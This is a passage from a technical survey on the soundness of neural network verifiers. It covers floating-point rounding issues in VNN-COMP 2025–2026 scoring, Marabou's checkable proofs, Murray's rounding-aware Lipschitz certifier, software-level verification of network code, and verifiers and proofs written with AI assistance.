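Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results both without a tolerance and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In the totals, the tolerance changed 433 "holds" answers from correct to wrong: 382 from SobolBox, 19 from NNV, 18 from CORA, 12 from NeuralSAT and 2 from PyRAT. The number of correct counterexamples did not change for any tool. Some of the 433 answers may really be false, especially SobolBox's, but a counterexample that needs a tolerance cannot establish that. The official ranking used the scores without the tolerance.

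Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the stated limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input, using a processor with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any "holds" answer. If the output misses violating the property by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool receives 10 points, but the counterexample does not refute other tools' "holds" answers. In the example above, x = 1 gives y = 1, which is within 10⁻⁴ of the threshold. One tool could submit this input and another could prove the property, and both would receive full points.

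This is a reasonable compromise, and it brings the competition closer to dReal's definition. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding. If a property holds for the formula by a margin of 10⁻⁹, rounding in the reference run could produce an apparent violation, and a correct proof would again lose 150 points. The competition cannot fully avoid such conflicts because it judges proofs about the formula by running the program.

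### Wrong answers in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the number of wrong answers in the regular track. A dash means that the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
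| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 |

The large numbers for 2026 probably come more from bad counterexamples than from false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and Agate received credit for none of them.

NeuralSAT's team listed the same software version in both years, but its wrong answers rose from 5 to 94. The safeNLP benchmark, where 662 properties are false, accounted for 86 of the 94. NeuralSAT found 573 valid counterexamples there, and adding the 86 wrong answers would bring the total to 659. The most likely explanation is that the stricter check rejected counterexamples that earlier competitions would have accepted, for instance because an input lay slightly outside its permitted range. The same probably applies to nnenum, which had 54 of its 58 wrong answers on safeNLP.

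All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers came from SAT ReLU, whose networks encode logical formulas. A counterexample in SAT ReLU must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, so a numerical search that stops slightly short of 1 may not have found a counterexample.

SobolBox improved mainly by making fewer claims. Its correct "holds" answers fell from 1,122 in 2025 to 204 in 2026.

These counts are a weak measure of soundness, since a false "holds" appears in them only if a competitor refutes it. They are still some evidence against gross errors in the leading tools. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT together gave nearly 9,000 correct answers and one wrong one. But the competition would miss most errors caused by rounding in the sixteenth digit, just as random testing misses them in hybrid-system tools.

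Of the 13 tools described in 2026, only PyRAT is described as guaranteeing floating-point soundness, and only when it runs on a CPU. It uses a GPU for larger networks. By comparison, three of the six tools in that year's nonlinear hybrid-systems category guaranteed that their results accounted for rounding.

### Marabou's proofs

One remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check, as dReal does. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature network verifier directly would be nearly infeasible, because such verifiers are large, complex libraries.

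A proof of "violated" is only an input to run through the network. A proof of "holds" has to rule out every input. Marabou does this with a tree of cases and an arithmetic contradiction for each case. Take the network from the first section again, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) with x between 0 and 1, and suppose that y could be at least 0.8. The tree splits on the second unit:

- If the unit is inactive, then x ≤ 0.5 and y = x. Together with y ≥ 0.8, this gives 0.5 ≥ 0.8.
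- If the unit is active, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Together with y ≥ 0.8, this also gives 0.5 ≥ 0.8.

Both cases are impossible, so the property holds. In larger networks, the contradiction comes from multiplying many inequalities by suitable numbers and adding the results. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such numbers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The proof lists these numbers, so the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the tree covers every case.

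The main drawback is the size of the proof. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and a complete proof may need a lot of memory even for a small network. Reluplex made 1.5 million splits on one ACAS Xu property. If each case needed 300 eight-byte multipliers, one for each ReLU, a proof with that many cases would take about 3.6 gigabytes.

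Marabou's first proof checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle make it accept an invalid proof. Researchers then wrote a checker in Imandra, a language that lets programmers prove properties of their code. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this checker as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's proofs cover networks with several piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. They would not have covered the transformers on which Marabou failed in 2024, because those have other kinds of layers. The proofs are also about the network's mathematical formula, not its execution on a computer. Even if a perfect checker accepted a correct proof about one of the specially designed networks of Szász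 and colleagues, that network could still misbehave when run.

The competition does not yet require such proofs. Its 2025 and 2026 reports describe proofs of "holds" as a longer-term goal. That goal would be hard for some newer verifiers to meet. For example, NNV and n2v each include a method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which a tree of contradictions cannot express.

### Certifiers that allow for the network's rounding

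Murray's certifier covers the floating-point execution itself. It extends a simpler check that bounds how quickly the network's scores can change. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.5, and its lead can shrink by at most 1.2 per unit of change in the image. A change of size 0.3 can then reduce the lead by at most 0.36, so the label stays the same. The factor 1.2, called a Lipschitz constant, takes some work to compute, but only once per network. After that, each image takes a few milliseconds to check.

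Tobler and colleagues had already built a formally verified certifier of this kind, the one in which Murray found false certificates. It computes with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the check, but it assumes that the network also computes exactly. Rounding can make the network's outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant, and using a larger constant in the check would not fix the problem.

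Murray therefore keeps the constant for the formula and adds a separate bound on the rounding errors. If rounding could reduce the lead by another 0.1 in the example above, the total of 0.46 would still be less than 0.5 and the certificate would remain valid. If it could reduce the lead by 0.2, the certifier could not issue one. The rounding bound has to cover the original image and every permitted change to it.

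The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the certifier can certify for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column uses extra measurements from a 64-bit run of the network to tighten the bound.

| Test set | Ignoring the network's rounding | With the rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
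| EMNIST (62 kinds of character) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST (47 kinds of character) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where more than half of the certificates disappear. Murray attributes the difference to the photographs, whose 3,072 values make the input large compared with the permitted change, and larger inputs allow larger rounding errors. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network and loses only 1.2 percentage points.

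The network's numerical precision matters even more. In 64-bit arithmetic the certifier loses no certificates to the rounding bound, but in 16-bit arithmetic it cannot certify any input. This limits the method's use on hardware that uses short number formats to save time and memory.

The image networks from Tobler and colleagues have eight to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons. Exact fraction arithmetic was slow even at this size, and the one-time calculation took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray replaced the slowest part with 64-bit arithmetic and a proved bound on its errors, as ValidSDP does for matrices. The calculation for the whole network then took 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical results.

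Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, calling it the only other public verifier for networks of this size that accounts for floating-point execution. ERAN's 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of five image models. The comparison is approximate because ERAN uses a different measure of how much an image may change. Szász and colleagues also found that DeepPoly, the method behind this part of ERAN, gave wrong results on two of their test networks. A claim of floating-point soundness always depends on the precision and order of operations it covers.

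Murray's guarantee has such conditions too. It assumes standard rounding after every operation, including for extremely small numbers. TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, replaces some of these numbers with zero in 32-bit mode, so Murray ran the networks with simpler code. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour, but it has been proved only on paper.

### Verifying the program code

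Another approach is to verify the program that computes the network. C code normally specifies the precision and the order of operations, so the verifier and the network can follow the same rules. A verifier that analyzes the mathematical formula instead can prove properties that the program violates. For example, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid, never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic the result falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

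Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct answers. These ranged from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest undecided, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

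The tools also lacked full support for the standard mathematical library, which provides functions such as tanh. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but this helped very little. The tools improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark, so they may improve further.

Fixed-point arithmetic is another option. Its numbers are evenly spaced, which makes rounding errors easier to bound. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible way to achieve practically sound verification, but it requires changing the network's implementation.

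### Proofs and verifiers written by AI

Murray developed the theory in discussions with two AI systems, Claude Code and ChatGPT, then used them to write formal proofs in Rocq of every numbered result in the main theory. Rocq checks each proof step, as KeYmaera X's kernel does, but not whether the definitions describe actual floating-point arithmetic or whether the final theorem states what Murray intended. Murray therefore checked these by hand, along with a short list of standard facts about matrices that the proofs assume.

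The certifier is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python, also written with AI, and no proof covers it. Murray tested it against the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues, and the parts that ignore the network's rounding gave exactly the same results on three models. There is no verified program to compare with the parts that bound the rounding errors. A mistake there could still produce a false certificate, even though the theorem is correct.

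Vibecheck was also written with Claude Code, and the only evidence that its answers are correct comes from tests. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, it solved 3,108 of the 3,373 questions without a wrong answer. Of its answers, 1,947 were "holds", and no other tool refuted any of these. However, Vibecheck's published description mentions neither control of rounding errors nor proofs that a separate program could check.
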